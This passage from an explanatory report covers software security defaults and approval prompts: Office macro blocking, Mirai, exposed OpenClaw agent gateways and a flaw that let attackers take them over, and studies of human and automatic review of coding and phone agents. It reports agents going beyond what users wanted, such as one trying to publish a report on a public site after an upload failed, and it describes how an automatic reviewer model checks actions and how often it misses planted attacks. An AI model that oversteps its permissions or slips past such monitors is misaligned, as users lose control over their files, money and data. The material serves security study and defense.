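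In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button that let users enable them. It began the change, suspended it in July after customer complaints, and resumed it later that month. In *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), the security company Proofpoint counted the email campaigns it saw. Between October 2021 and June 2022, campaigns with macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66 percent, while campaigns with Windows shortcuts or container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, rose by nearly 175 percent.

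Criminals used containers such as disk images to get around Office's macro blocking. Windows marks a downloaded file with a hidden label recording that it came from the internet, and Office checks for that label before deciding whether to block macros. When someone downloaded a disk image, the image got the label but the document inside it did not. Microsoft corrected this in November 2022. Criminals then started using files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, whose pages could hold other files. Microsoft restricted those as well in 2023.

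Proofpoint's two percentages cannot show whether the total number of attacks fell, because they start from different numbers of campaigns. The period also ended before most users had the block, so criminals seem to have changed tactics in response to the announcement. This makes it harder to credit the default itself with the fall Proofpoint reported, but it suggests that criminals expected the block to work.

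Blocking macros forced criminals to rewrite their tools, but it did less than the firewall and AutoRun changes to reduce the number of people who would fall for the next attack. Blaster spread without any action by its victims, and a USB worm required them only to plug something in. Once those routes were closed, criminals had to persuade people to open a file, and many people would not, so the attacker's success rate s fell. By 2022 the victims of macro attacks were already opening attachments and pressing buttons, and a shortcut inside a disk image required about the same effort.

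### Mirai and factory passwords

In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers by logging in with their factory-set usernames and passwords. Manufacturers had shipped whole product lines with the same username and password, and Mirai carried a list of about 60 such pairs. It scanned random internet addresses for devices that answered on Telnet, an old service for remote control, and tried pairs from the list on each one.

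*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) tracked Mirai's growth with data from several networks. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at around 600,000. Its operators used the devices to flood other people's servers with traffic, and in September 2016 they knocked the journalist Brian Krebs's website offline. In October, an attack on Dyn, a company that directed traffic for many large websites, made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for many users.

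The owners had little reason to notice, since an infected camera still worked. Some could not have fixed the problem even if they had known, because the manufacturer had built the password into the device's software and the settings page did not change it. In the example at the start of this section, a fixed password like this would reduce the share of users who correct the setting from 5 percent to zero.

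Mirai's author published the code at the end of September 2016, and other criminals quickly adapted it. In November, a version that exploited a router flaw and needed no password cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Some governments have since required better factory passwords, but these would not have stopped that attack. The routers needed a software fix, and few people have ever updated a router by hand.

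### Updates that nobody has to install

Microsoft had published the fix for Blaster 26 days before the worm appeared, but millions of people had not installed it. How quickly users install a fix depends heavily on how much work the vendor leaves to them. Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich measured this for web browsers in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009). A browser reports its version to every website it visits, so they used Google's server logs to count how many users of each browser had the newest version on a given day.

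| Browser | How it updated | Users on the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Installed updates silently | 97% |
| Firefox | Asked the user, then installed | 85% |
| Safari | Relied on Apple's separate update program | 53% |
| Opera | Made the user download and reinstall it | 24% |

Three weeks after a fix, 30,000 of a million Chrome users would still be running the old version, compared with 760,000 of a million Opera users. An attacker exploiting a 26-day-old flaw would have about 25 times as many potential targets among the Opera users.

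Some of that difference may come from the users. Chrome was less than a year old and popular with enthusiasts, who tend to keep software current anyway. But Opera attracted enthusiasts too, and it came last. Google also had an interest in the result. The study measured which browser versions people were running, so it shows how fast updates reached people but not how many attacks those updates prevented.

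A faulty silent update can disable many machines at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update meant to protect their machines, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Microsoft thought Blaster had infected roughly as many PCs. Airlines and hospitals could not use the crashed machines for hours or days, though no data was stolen.

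### Counting exposed OpenClaw agents

An OpenClaw installation includes a gateway, which receives messages, passes them to the model and runs the tools. The user manages the gateway through a control interface in a web browser. In late January 2026, several groups started counting exposed instances, which are running copies of an agent whose control interface can be reached from the public internet.

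MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks, reports that one researcher found hundreds of exposed agents on 25 January. Underhill (2026) reported the first large count, made by the scanning company Censys, in *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. *Known Vulnerabilities*, a page on an unofficial documentation site, lists later counts.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Exposed instances | How they recognised OpenClaw |
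|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Title of the control page |
| 2 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Icon of the control page |
| 9 February | Shodan | 42,665 | Features of the service |
| 9 February | Unnamed follow-up scans | Over 135,000 | Broader detection |

The counts in the last two rows have the same date but differ threefold, so some of the apparent growth comes from differences in method. Censys's series is better evidence of growth because one company produced all of it, and it rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Even that count may be low, since Censys searched for page titles containing the project's earlier names and may have missed copies behind another server.

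According to Underhill, most of the reachable copies that Censys found still required a token, a long password that the software generates, to get in. But *Known Vulnerabilities* cites a finding by the security company JFrog that 93.4 percent of reachable copies had critical flaws allowing an attacker to bypass authentication. Both could be true if JFrog counted every copy running a flawed version, whether or not the flaw worked on that machine.

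MITRE's account shows what an intruder could get. A researcher read the passwords and keys for connected services from a configuration file, then typed requests into the chat window to make the agent run commands with full control of its container.

About 30 percent of the copies that Censys found were on servers rented from Alibaba Cloud, although Underhill cautions that this may reflect what the scanner could detect. A rented server usually has a public address, while a laptop at home is usually behind a router that blocks unsolicited incoming connections. The scans therefore provide little information about an agent on a retiree's laptop, which could be badly set up in other ways and never appear in them.

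### Who opened the gateway

The sources disagree about the cause. *Known Vulnerabilities*, an unofficial page, attributes the exposure to an old default under which the gateway listened on 0.0.0.0, which means every network the machine is connected to. If that is right, OpenClaw repeated the mistake Microsoft made with the XP firewall. Underhill writes that OpenClaw listens only locally by design and that many operators chose to expose it.

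The project's documentation supports Underhill's account of the ordinary installation. The version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) dated 25 January, six days before the Censys count, gives the default as "loopback", which lets only programs on the same machine connect. It tells users never to expose the gateway on 0.0.0.0 without authentication. The unofficial page illustrates the supposed old default with a setting called "host", but the equivalent setting in the January documentation is called "bind". Versions from November and December could have behaved differently, but the project had few users then.

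Installing OpenClaw with Docker sets a different default, "lan". Docker runs a program in a container, a closed-off environment with its own network, and "lan" lets the gateway accept connections from outside that container. According to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage*, the Docker setup uses this default because a gateway that listened only locally would accept connections only from inside the container, so the owner's browser could not open the control page.

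The setup files expose the gateway more than that reason requires. In a version from March 2026, OpenClaw publishes the gateway's port without specifying an address on the host machine, so Docker accepts connections on all of the machine's networks. Specifying the machine's local address would have kept the control page working for the owner and blocked everyone else. As it is, other devices on the same Wi-Fi can reach a gateway on a home laptop, and anyone can reach one on a rented server with a public address unless a firewall blocks them. OpenClaw's documentation warns that a common Linux firewall may not, because traffic to a container takes a different path through the system.

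*Docker* (2026), OpenClaw's guide, says the setup script generates a token, so a stranger who reaches the page should still need the token to get in. The same guide describes Docker as optional and directs people who run the agent on their own machine to the normal installation. The March files do not show what the Docker setup did in January, and none of the scans recorded how people had installed their copies.

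Some owners also became exposed without changing the safe setting. They used a reverse proxy, a web server that accepts visitors from the internet and passes their requests to another program, for example so they could reach their agent from a phone. The gateway automatically approved connections from its own machine, and when the proxy ran on that machine, every visitor seemed to connect from there. The January documentation describes a setting that lists trusted proxies so that the gateway can distinguish outside visitors from local connections, but the owner had to know about it.

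The network default was therefore bad in the Docker setup, at least from March, but not in the ordinary installation. In the proxy case, the weak point was whom the gateway trusted by default. This is a better record than Windows XP had in 2001. By January, OpenClaw also had a sound default for incoming messages. An unknown sender got a pairing code, and the agent ignored the message until the owner approved it. Good defaults do not help a novice who hires an engineer to put the agent on a rented server and choose the settings.

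### A flaw that local-only copies shared

In January, a flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, made even owners who kept the gateway strictly local vulnerable. It affected every version before 2026.1.29 and scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) explains how it worked.

The control page could take the gateway's address from the link that opened it. As soon as the page loaded, it connected to that address without checking it and sent the owner's stored token. An attacker could therefore write a link that gave their own server as the gateway. If the owner clicked the link or visited a malicious site, the page sent the token to the attacker, who could then connect to the real gateway, loosen its settings and run commands on the machine.

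Listening only for local connections did not protect the agent, because the owner's browser made the connection from inside. MITRE adds that the attack took milliseconds and that an intruder could switch off the agent's requests for confirmation and escape its sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on its machine. A safe default that keeps strangers from connecting cannot protect against an error in a part of the program that the user has good reason to open.

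OpenClaw released the fix on 30 January, three days before GitHub's advisory appeared. The control page now connects to a new gateway address only after the user confirms it. But owners had to update to get the fix, and *Known Vulnerabilities* instructs them to type one command to update and another to check the version number. Of the 42,665 copies that Shodan found ten days later, 15,200, or 36 percent, were vulnerable to attackers running commands on them.

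The page does not list the flaws in those copies, so 36 percent is not necessarily the share that had missed this one fix. Not all of the copies belonged to novices, either. But a large minority of owners were still open to a complete takeover, even though the agent had a great deal of access and its security was in the news at the time. By comparison, only 3 percent of Chrome users in 2009 were still on an old version after three weeks.

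In August, OpenClaw 2.0 moved the agent's stored conversations into a database. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advised users to back up their data before upgrading. That is sensible advice for an administrator, but many novices will take it as a reason not to upgrade an agent that already works.

### The sandbox that is off

The clearest unsafe default in OpenClaw is the agent's access to the user's machine. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* states that sandboxing is off by default, and that the tools then run directly on that machine. TechSpot reported that sandboxing was still off by default in version 2.0, which made installation easier for beginners.

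When the sandbox is on, its containers by default have no network connection and cannot access the agent's working folder. Setting it up takes some skill, because the standard version runs on Docker, and a user who installed OpenClaw in the usual way first has to build a container image by entering a block of commands. If the image is missing, the agent's tools stop with an error until the user builds it. A one-click setting might attract 5 percent of users, and the share of novices who will build a container image is probably much smaller.

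The developers have a reason for leaving the strict sandbox off by default. A sandbox that hid Luo's files would have saved them, but it would also have kept the agent from sorting them. If OpenClaw turned the strict sandbox on for everyone, many users would find that their agent could not do what they had installed it for, and they would look up how to turn the sandbox off. The share who undo the default might then be closer to 40 percent than to 5 percent.

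A setting between the two extremes could limit the agent to one folder that the user chooses and keep a copy of anything it deletes. TechSpot reports that version 2.0 added some measures of this kind, including file access limited to the agent's workspace and a way to keep passwords out of the conversation. Other developers have made similar choices about sandboxes. According to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user has to turn on the sandbox in Anthropic's coding agent, and it covers the commands the agent runs but not its tools for reading and changing files. But Claude Code began as a tool for programmers, who are much more likely than novices to find the setting.

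### Agents that the vendor can update

OpenClaw's owners have to install each fix themselves, but many other agents run wholly or partly on the vendor's computers. If a flaw like CVE-2026-25253 were in the part the vendor runs, the vendor could fix it without any user having to read an advisory or type a command. Blaster infected the computers of people who had not installed a month-old fix, and there would be no such group if the vendor installed the fix itself.

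A vendor that hosts its agent can also correct a bad default after release, and the change could take an afternoon. Microsoft took more than nine years, from October 2001 to February 2011, to turn on the XP firewall and turn off AutoRun on machines already sold. The makers of the devices that Mirai infected often had no way to update them remotely.

A company can also use automatic updates to weaken security. Microsoft suspended its block on macros in July 2022 after customers complained, and a company that earns money from its agent will face similar complaints about any default that makes the agent less useful. It could loosen a setting for a million people as quickly as it tightened it, and most of them would not notice. An ordinary mistake in an update can cause harm on that scale too, as when CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

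Central updates also protect an agent less than they protect a browser. A vendor can use them to repair faulty code within hours but cannot remove prompt injection with a patch, and an update does not revoke permissions a user has already given.

Software can also update quickly without being hosted. In 2009, Chrome ran on people's own computers, and its updates reached 97 percent of them within three weeks. OpenClaw could install its fixes the same way. Users would then have to trust the project's release process with everything their agent can reach, and attackers know that access is valuable. The attack on the coding assistant Cline delivered unwanted copies of OpenClaw through an official update.

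## Permissions and approval prompts

Automatic updates can repair an agent's code, but someone still has to decide whether the agent should delete a particular folder or send a particular email. Many agents leave that decision to the user through an approval prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse one action before it happens. Novices can use these prompts without learning any settings, which seems to keep them in control. But each prompt requires a security decision in the middle of another task, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a day.

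### Why people stop reading

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful (the figures are invented). A user who spends ten seconds reading each request will read for nearly three hours over ten days to come across one harmful request. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $56. Reading every request is therefore worthwhile only if the average harmful action would cost the user more than $56, or more than $111 if the user recognises only half of the harmful requests.

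At first the user probably reads each prompt. But the requests keep turning out to be harmless, so the user learns that "Allow" is the right answer, as it is 999 times out of 1,000. When a harmful request arrives, it looks like the hundreds the user has already approved. The prompt gives little reason to look harder, because it often names a command or a system component without explaining what would happen to the user's files or money. Reading slowly doesn't help someone who does not know what the command does. Refusing also stops the task immediately and forces the user to find another way to finish it, while approving causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

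### Windows Vista

Microsoft introduced approval prompts to the general public with Windows Vista, which reached shops in January 2007. In *User Account Control* (2008), Fathi, the company's vice president for the core of Windows, explained why. Excluding machines in companies and in families that used parental controls, three-quarters had a single account with full control of the system, and programmers wrote software that assumed such control. Vista gave these users ordinary rights and withheld full rights until they were needed. When a program tried to change the system, Vista switched to a separate screen that malicious software could not imitate and asked the user to approve the change.

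In Vista's first months, people saw at least one approval prompt in half of their sessions, and 775,312 different programs produced them. Windows itself caused about 40 percent of the prompts. Home users approved 89 percent of the prompts they saw, and 91 percent after the first service pack.

A high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading the prompts. If 95 percent of requests are harmless, someone who reads every prompt and judges it correctly will approve 95 percent of them. A laboratory study that Fathi mentions is better evidence, because only 13 percent of its participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. When Microsoft tested new designs that named the program's publisher and showed where the file came from, 83 percent could explain the prompt. That is a large improvement in understanding, but it does not show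 how many people would have refused a harmful program.

According to Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*, the feature was meant partly to protect users but mainly to get more of them to work with ordinary rights, which would force developers to write programs that could run with those rights. The prompts served that purpose well. By August 2008 the number of programs and tasks that triggered them had fallen by 78 percent, to 168,149, and the share of sessions with a prompt had fallen from 50 to 33 percent. Some of the second drop happened because a new computer needs more changes than one its owner has already set up.

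There is less room for that kind of pressure with agents. A Vista prompt named a program, and the program's maker could rewrite it to need fewer rights. An agent composes its commands as it works, so the company behind it largely controls how often it prompts the user. The company can reduce the prompts by making the agent need fewer rights, or simply by having it ask for approval less often.

### Android's list of permissions

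Android, Google's operating system for phones, originally listed the permissions an app requested before installing it. The user could accept the whole list or not install the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 choose and install apps on their own phones. They met the 25 in a coffee shop and did not tell them that the study was about security.

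In both groups, about 17 percent looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people in the second group whom the researchers could classify, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. Three of those who knew about it had once read the lists but had given up. Around nine in ten apps displayed such a warning, so it was little help in identifying the dangerous ones.

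The survey also asked each person what three of the permissions meant. Only 8 of 302 respondents got all three right. The marking was strict, and 53 percent of answers included at least one correct choice. But Android's wording caused some of the errors. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32 percent thought it let an app charge their credit card. Only 35 percent knew that it let the app make calls.

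A minority did use the lists, and one in five of the people in the coffee shop could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues thought this minority could protect the rest through user reviews, which 22 of the 25 read before installing. An app asks everyone for the same permissions, so one careful person can warn thousands. An agent's request to delete a certain folder usually comes up once, on one person's machine, so nobody else will have reviewed it.

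Phones later switched to showing a permission prompt when an app first needs something, such as the camera. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that this suits an app that needs a few permissions but not an agent that may need many pieces of personal data for one errand. Asking in advance does not suit agents either, because nobody knows beforehand which data an errand will require.

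### Warnings that people heed

Browser warnings are the best evidence that people heed some security messages, though Vista and Android might suggest otherwise. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013, using data that Chrome and Firefox users had agreed to share. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past to reach the site.

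| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site imitates another to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back from at least three-quarters of the warnings about malware and imitation sites. Those warnings filled the whole page, advised the user to leave, and were nearly always right. Users also lost little by leaving, since they could usually go to another site. A warning about a site's identity can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set something up badly.

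Chrome's identity warning did worst partly because Chrome repeated it on every visit, while Firefox normally remembered that the user had accepted a site. Someone who avoids one badly configured site and visits another nine times will click past nine warnings out of ten in Chrome, but only one out of two in Firefox. Chrome users also showed signs of fatigue. They clicked past the most common identity error 82 percent of the time and past expired certificates, which were rarer, 57 percent of the time. They also dismissed the common error faster.

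Requiring more clicks did not make people more likely to heed a warning. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users got past it more often. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and that extra clicks rarely change their minds.

Earlier experiments had found that people ignored warnings much more often. In one laboratory study, 80 percent of participants clicked past a Firefox identity warning similar to the one that 33 percent clicked past at home. Some of the difference may come from changes in wording. But 46 percent of the laboratory participants said they had continued because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Experiments on agents have the same weakness, because participants rarely have anything of their own to lose.

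### What agents ask

An agent's approval prompts are more like Chrome's identity warning than a malware warning. They are frequent and usually harmless, and most do not recommend an answer. They can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cargo build", a routine command that assembles a program from its parts. If one of those parts is malicious, the command can also read the user's secret login key. The prompt shows the same two words in both cases, so even an expert who reads it carefully may approve the theft.

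Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, that damaged or leaked files or could be made to do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what would happen. People seldom report accidents that a prompt prevented, so we cannot tell from these numbers how often review works.

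Some users try to get the same protection by typing an instruction, as Summer Yue did when telling OpenClaw to confirm before acting. Such an instruction is only more text for the model, and no separate program enforces it, but a novice could easily mistake the model's promise to follow it for a working control. In 56 of the 290 reports, a model failed to follow explicit instructions. In 28 of those, the software had dropped the instruction from the model's input when condensing a long session.

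Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the largest published set of usage figures. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97 percent of permission prompts. One in four interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses the checks. About 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some of those commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything.

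The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. It comes up once, and rejecting it leads to a better plan instead of a stalled task. The higher rejection rate fits the evidence from browsers, but people also reject plans because they dislike a design or forgot to mention something. The gap between 3 and 39 percent therefore overstates the difference in how closely they read.

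### How automatic review works

With automatic review, a model or program allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. The agent can read files and edit them inside the current project without a check. A second model reviews other actions. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain hostile text.

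The second model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks it again with step-by-step reasoning. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software asks the user what to do. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The second model blocked the attempt and asked the user how to proceed.

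Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The quick check alone flagged 8.5 percent of them, and the full process blocked 0.4 percent. The reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, it could treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a set of proposed changes, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

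When harmful actions are rare, most blocks will be false alarms even if the reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If ten of 10,000 actions were harmful, the reviewer would catch about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. If every block led to a prompt, users would soon learn to dismiss those prompts too, so it matters that the agent usually gets to try another way first.

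Anthropic conceded that someone who carefully checks every action might be worse off with automatic review. The company recommended automatic review for people who would otherwise turn the checks off, but advised against replacing careful human review with it when the stakes are high.

### The test with 1,053 testers

By August 2026 Anthropic was ready to make automatic review the default, and it published an experiment to support the change. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

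The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while automatic review blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the automatic review disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated from that.

| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
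| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, the testers caught only six cases that the model had missed, shown in the top row. Using them as a second check, and blocking every command that either the testers or the model refused, would have raised the rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers also got worse with practice, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Automatic review did equally well throughout.

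The testers probably did worse than people would at home, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. In the studies of Firefox's identity warning, about 20 percent of people turned back in the laboratory and 67 percent in ordinary use. If the testers' catch rate rose by the same proportion when they worked on their own projects, they would catch about 46 percent of the dangerous commands, which is still only about half of what automatic review caught.

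Another reason for caution is that Anthropic had an interest in the result. It was justifying a new default that also lets its agent work longer without interruption, and it chose which comparisons to run. The 89 percent figure also doesn't account for false alarms, since a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. The 0.4 percent false-alarm rate comes from the earlier test on employees' work.

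Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose automatic review may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, also planted artificial attacks in records of coding sessions. The automatic reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

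### Everyday errands

Novices are more likely to ask an agent to book a taxi than to write code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages, deleting an old timesheet or buying a $25 lounge pass.

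One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and left the rest for the participant to decide. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automatic review | Wrote own rules |
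|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 on the spot, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for actions that read private information. All of those actions turned out to be unnecessary, but participants could not have known that when they wrote the rule.

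The reason they approved so much is less clear. People who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, so those who did were probably more permissive to begin with. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because 60 percent of unrequested actions went ahead across the whole group, compared with 40 percent among people asked to approve each action. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data are not enough to settle the question. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so a novice's sense of control is a poor guide to which design protects them.

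The difference between rules and approving each action remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between rules and automatic review did not. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group that wrote rules. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the rules did no better.

### Why the two studies disagree

Automatic review beat people by 75 percentage points in Anthropic's experiment, but in Yan's study the people who approved every action did about six points better than automatic review. Yan designed the study to test the rules and did not claim that this six-point difference was reliable. The disagreement between the two studies still needs explaining.

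Much of the answer is that Anthropic's reviewer could block an action, while Yan's could only allow it or pass it to the participant. Yan's model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so it made none of the mistakes that Anthropic counted. The participants then approved those actions 46 percent of the time. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the tasks required.

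Participants in Yan's study also performed far better than Anthropic's testers, catching 60 percent instead of 14. Their prompts described actions in plain language, with the amount of money or the recipient, while Anthropic's testers read commands. In the group asked to approve every action, seven of the 18 prompts deserved a refusal, compared with one per session for the testers. Yan's study took only about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to get bored. They had also just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do, which probably put them on their guard.

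The two studies also counted different kinds of mistakes. The commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, but some of the unrequested actions in Yan's were things a reasonable person might welcome. A user who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, and 88 percent of participants asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

The results suggest that people can judge a few plainly worded requests about everyday matters, though not very reliably, and that they do badly with a long series of technical ones. Neither study followed novices through weeks of real use. If novices decline after 50 prompts as the testers did, the 60 percent in Yan's study would soon fall with an agent that asks 18 times a day.

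### What users can control

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents to see what other choices users have. The proposals had three main aims: to require little work from users, to give rules a precise meaning, and to enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

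The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to rely on automatic review that users could barely see or adjust. Some of the controls were also misleading. Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw access to a folder within the app once they had granted it, and old sessions kept that access when reopened. Ordinary ChatGPT needed approval to open Gmail, but its agent mode opened Gmail through a remote browser for which users could not set permissions. Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed them since.

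Wu and colleagues propose learning from the user's own choices. They asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in various situations, then built a model to predict the answers. The model was right 85.1 percent of the time overall, and 66.9 percent when it had no record of the person's earlier decisions. A system like this could spare people many prompts while respecting their different preferences. But it learns what users would choose, and the study's participants often gave too much access or too little. A model trained on the choices of Yan's participants would have learned to approve many of the unrequested actions.

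### Agents that press "Allow" themselves

An agent that operates an Android phone can encounter the permission requests that people see. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes what happens when nobody else is there to answer them. The researchers gave four models 67 ordinary phone tasks and interrupted each task with a permission request. Some requests were necessary, such as notifications for an alarm clock, which cannot ring without them. Others were unnecessary, such as microphone access for the same clock so that the user could stop the alarm by voice. The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to deny anything not strictly necessary.

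| Model | Needless requests granted | With strict instruction | Necessary requests granted | With strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 16.2% |

The strict instruction nearly eliminated needless permissions, but it also made the agents refuse most of the necessary ones. A milder instruction, to ask whether the task required the permission, worked better for some models. It cut Gemini's needless grants to 22.7 percent and kept 94 percent of its necessary ones. The name of the requesting app also affected the models' decisions. During calendar tasks, the models granted a request from the Calendar app 26 times out of 32, but never granted it when the researchers gave the app a music player's name and changed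 nothing else.

Newer models may do better, and the study covered only five apps. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that any model makes a good reviewer. In these tests, the model that was trying to finish the task also decided on the permissions, so refusing one could hinder its work, as it can for a person. Anthropic gives the decision to a separate model that does not see the agent's reasons. The phone researchers suggest a similar separation but did not test it.

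### Automatic review as the default

Claude Code began using automatic review by default on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic notes that the figures it published in August are only for Claude Code. The change therefore extended automatic review from programmers' commands, where the company had tested it most thoroughly, to tasks for people who may never have seen a command line.

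Yan's study gives a small indication of how the evidence from programming might carry over to errands, because its reviewer was also a Claude model. The reviewer flagged every action it should have, but it also flagged three of the 11 necessary ones, or 27 percent. On programmers' work, Anthropic's full process had blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. Yan's study used 18 scripted actions, too few for a reliable rate, and flagging an action passes it to the user, which is milder than blocking it. But errands may well be harder to review than code, since whether a purchase is welcome depends more on the person than on the action.

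A novice mainly gains a reviewer that can interpret the command and checks the five-hundredth action as carefully as the first. It also needs no setup, which matters because so few people change defaults. Judging by Claude Code's users, most people would otherwise approve nearly everything or turn the checks off, rather than read each prompt carefully.

A novice who relies on a general reviewer gives up some knowledge of what the agent is doing, and may miss actions that are unwanted but not dangerous. The reviewer can detect a mass deletion, but not that a particular photograph is the only copy. It has to infer consent from what the user typed, so a vague request gives it little evidence. Its users are also all exposed to the same mistakes, as users of a common operating system are exposed to the same flaws.

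Letting users reverse an agent's actions solves part of the problem. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid it in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. A version for beginners could have saved the documents that Luo lost to QClaw. YoloFS can't reverse payments, sent emails or leaked passwords, so those still need a decision beforehand. But a novice is far more likely to read such prompts if they appear twice a week rather than 100 times a day.

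## How attackers trick users into installing harmful software

An approval prompt protects only a user who has some doubt about the request. Attackers use social engineering, which means tricking a person into doing something harmful, to try to remove that doubt before the prompt appears. The attack needs a lure to catch the person's attention, a plausible reason to act, and an action that the system permits. The attacker then needs a way to spread to more people or to make money.

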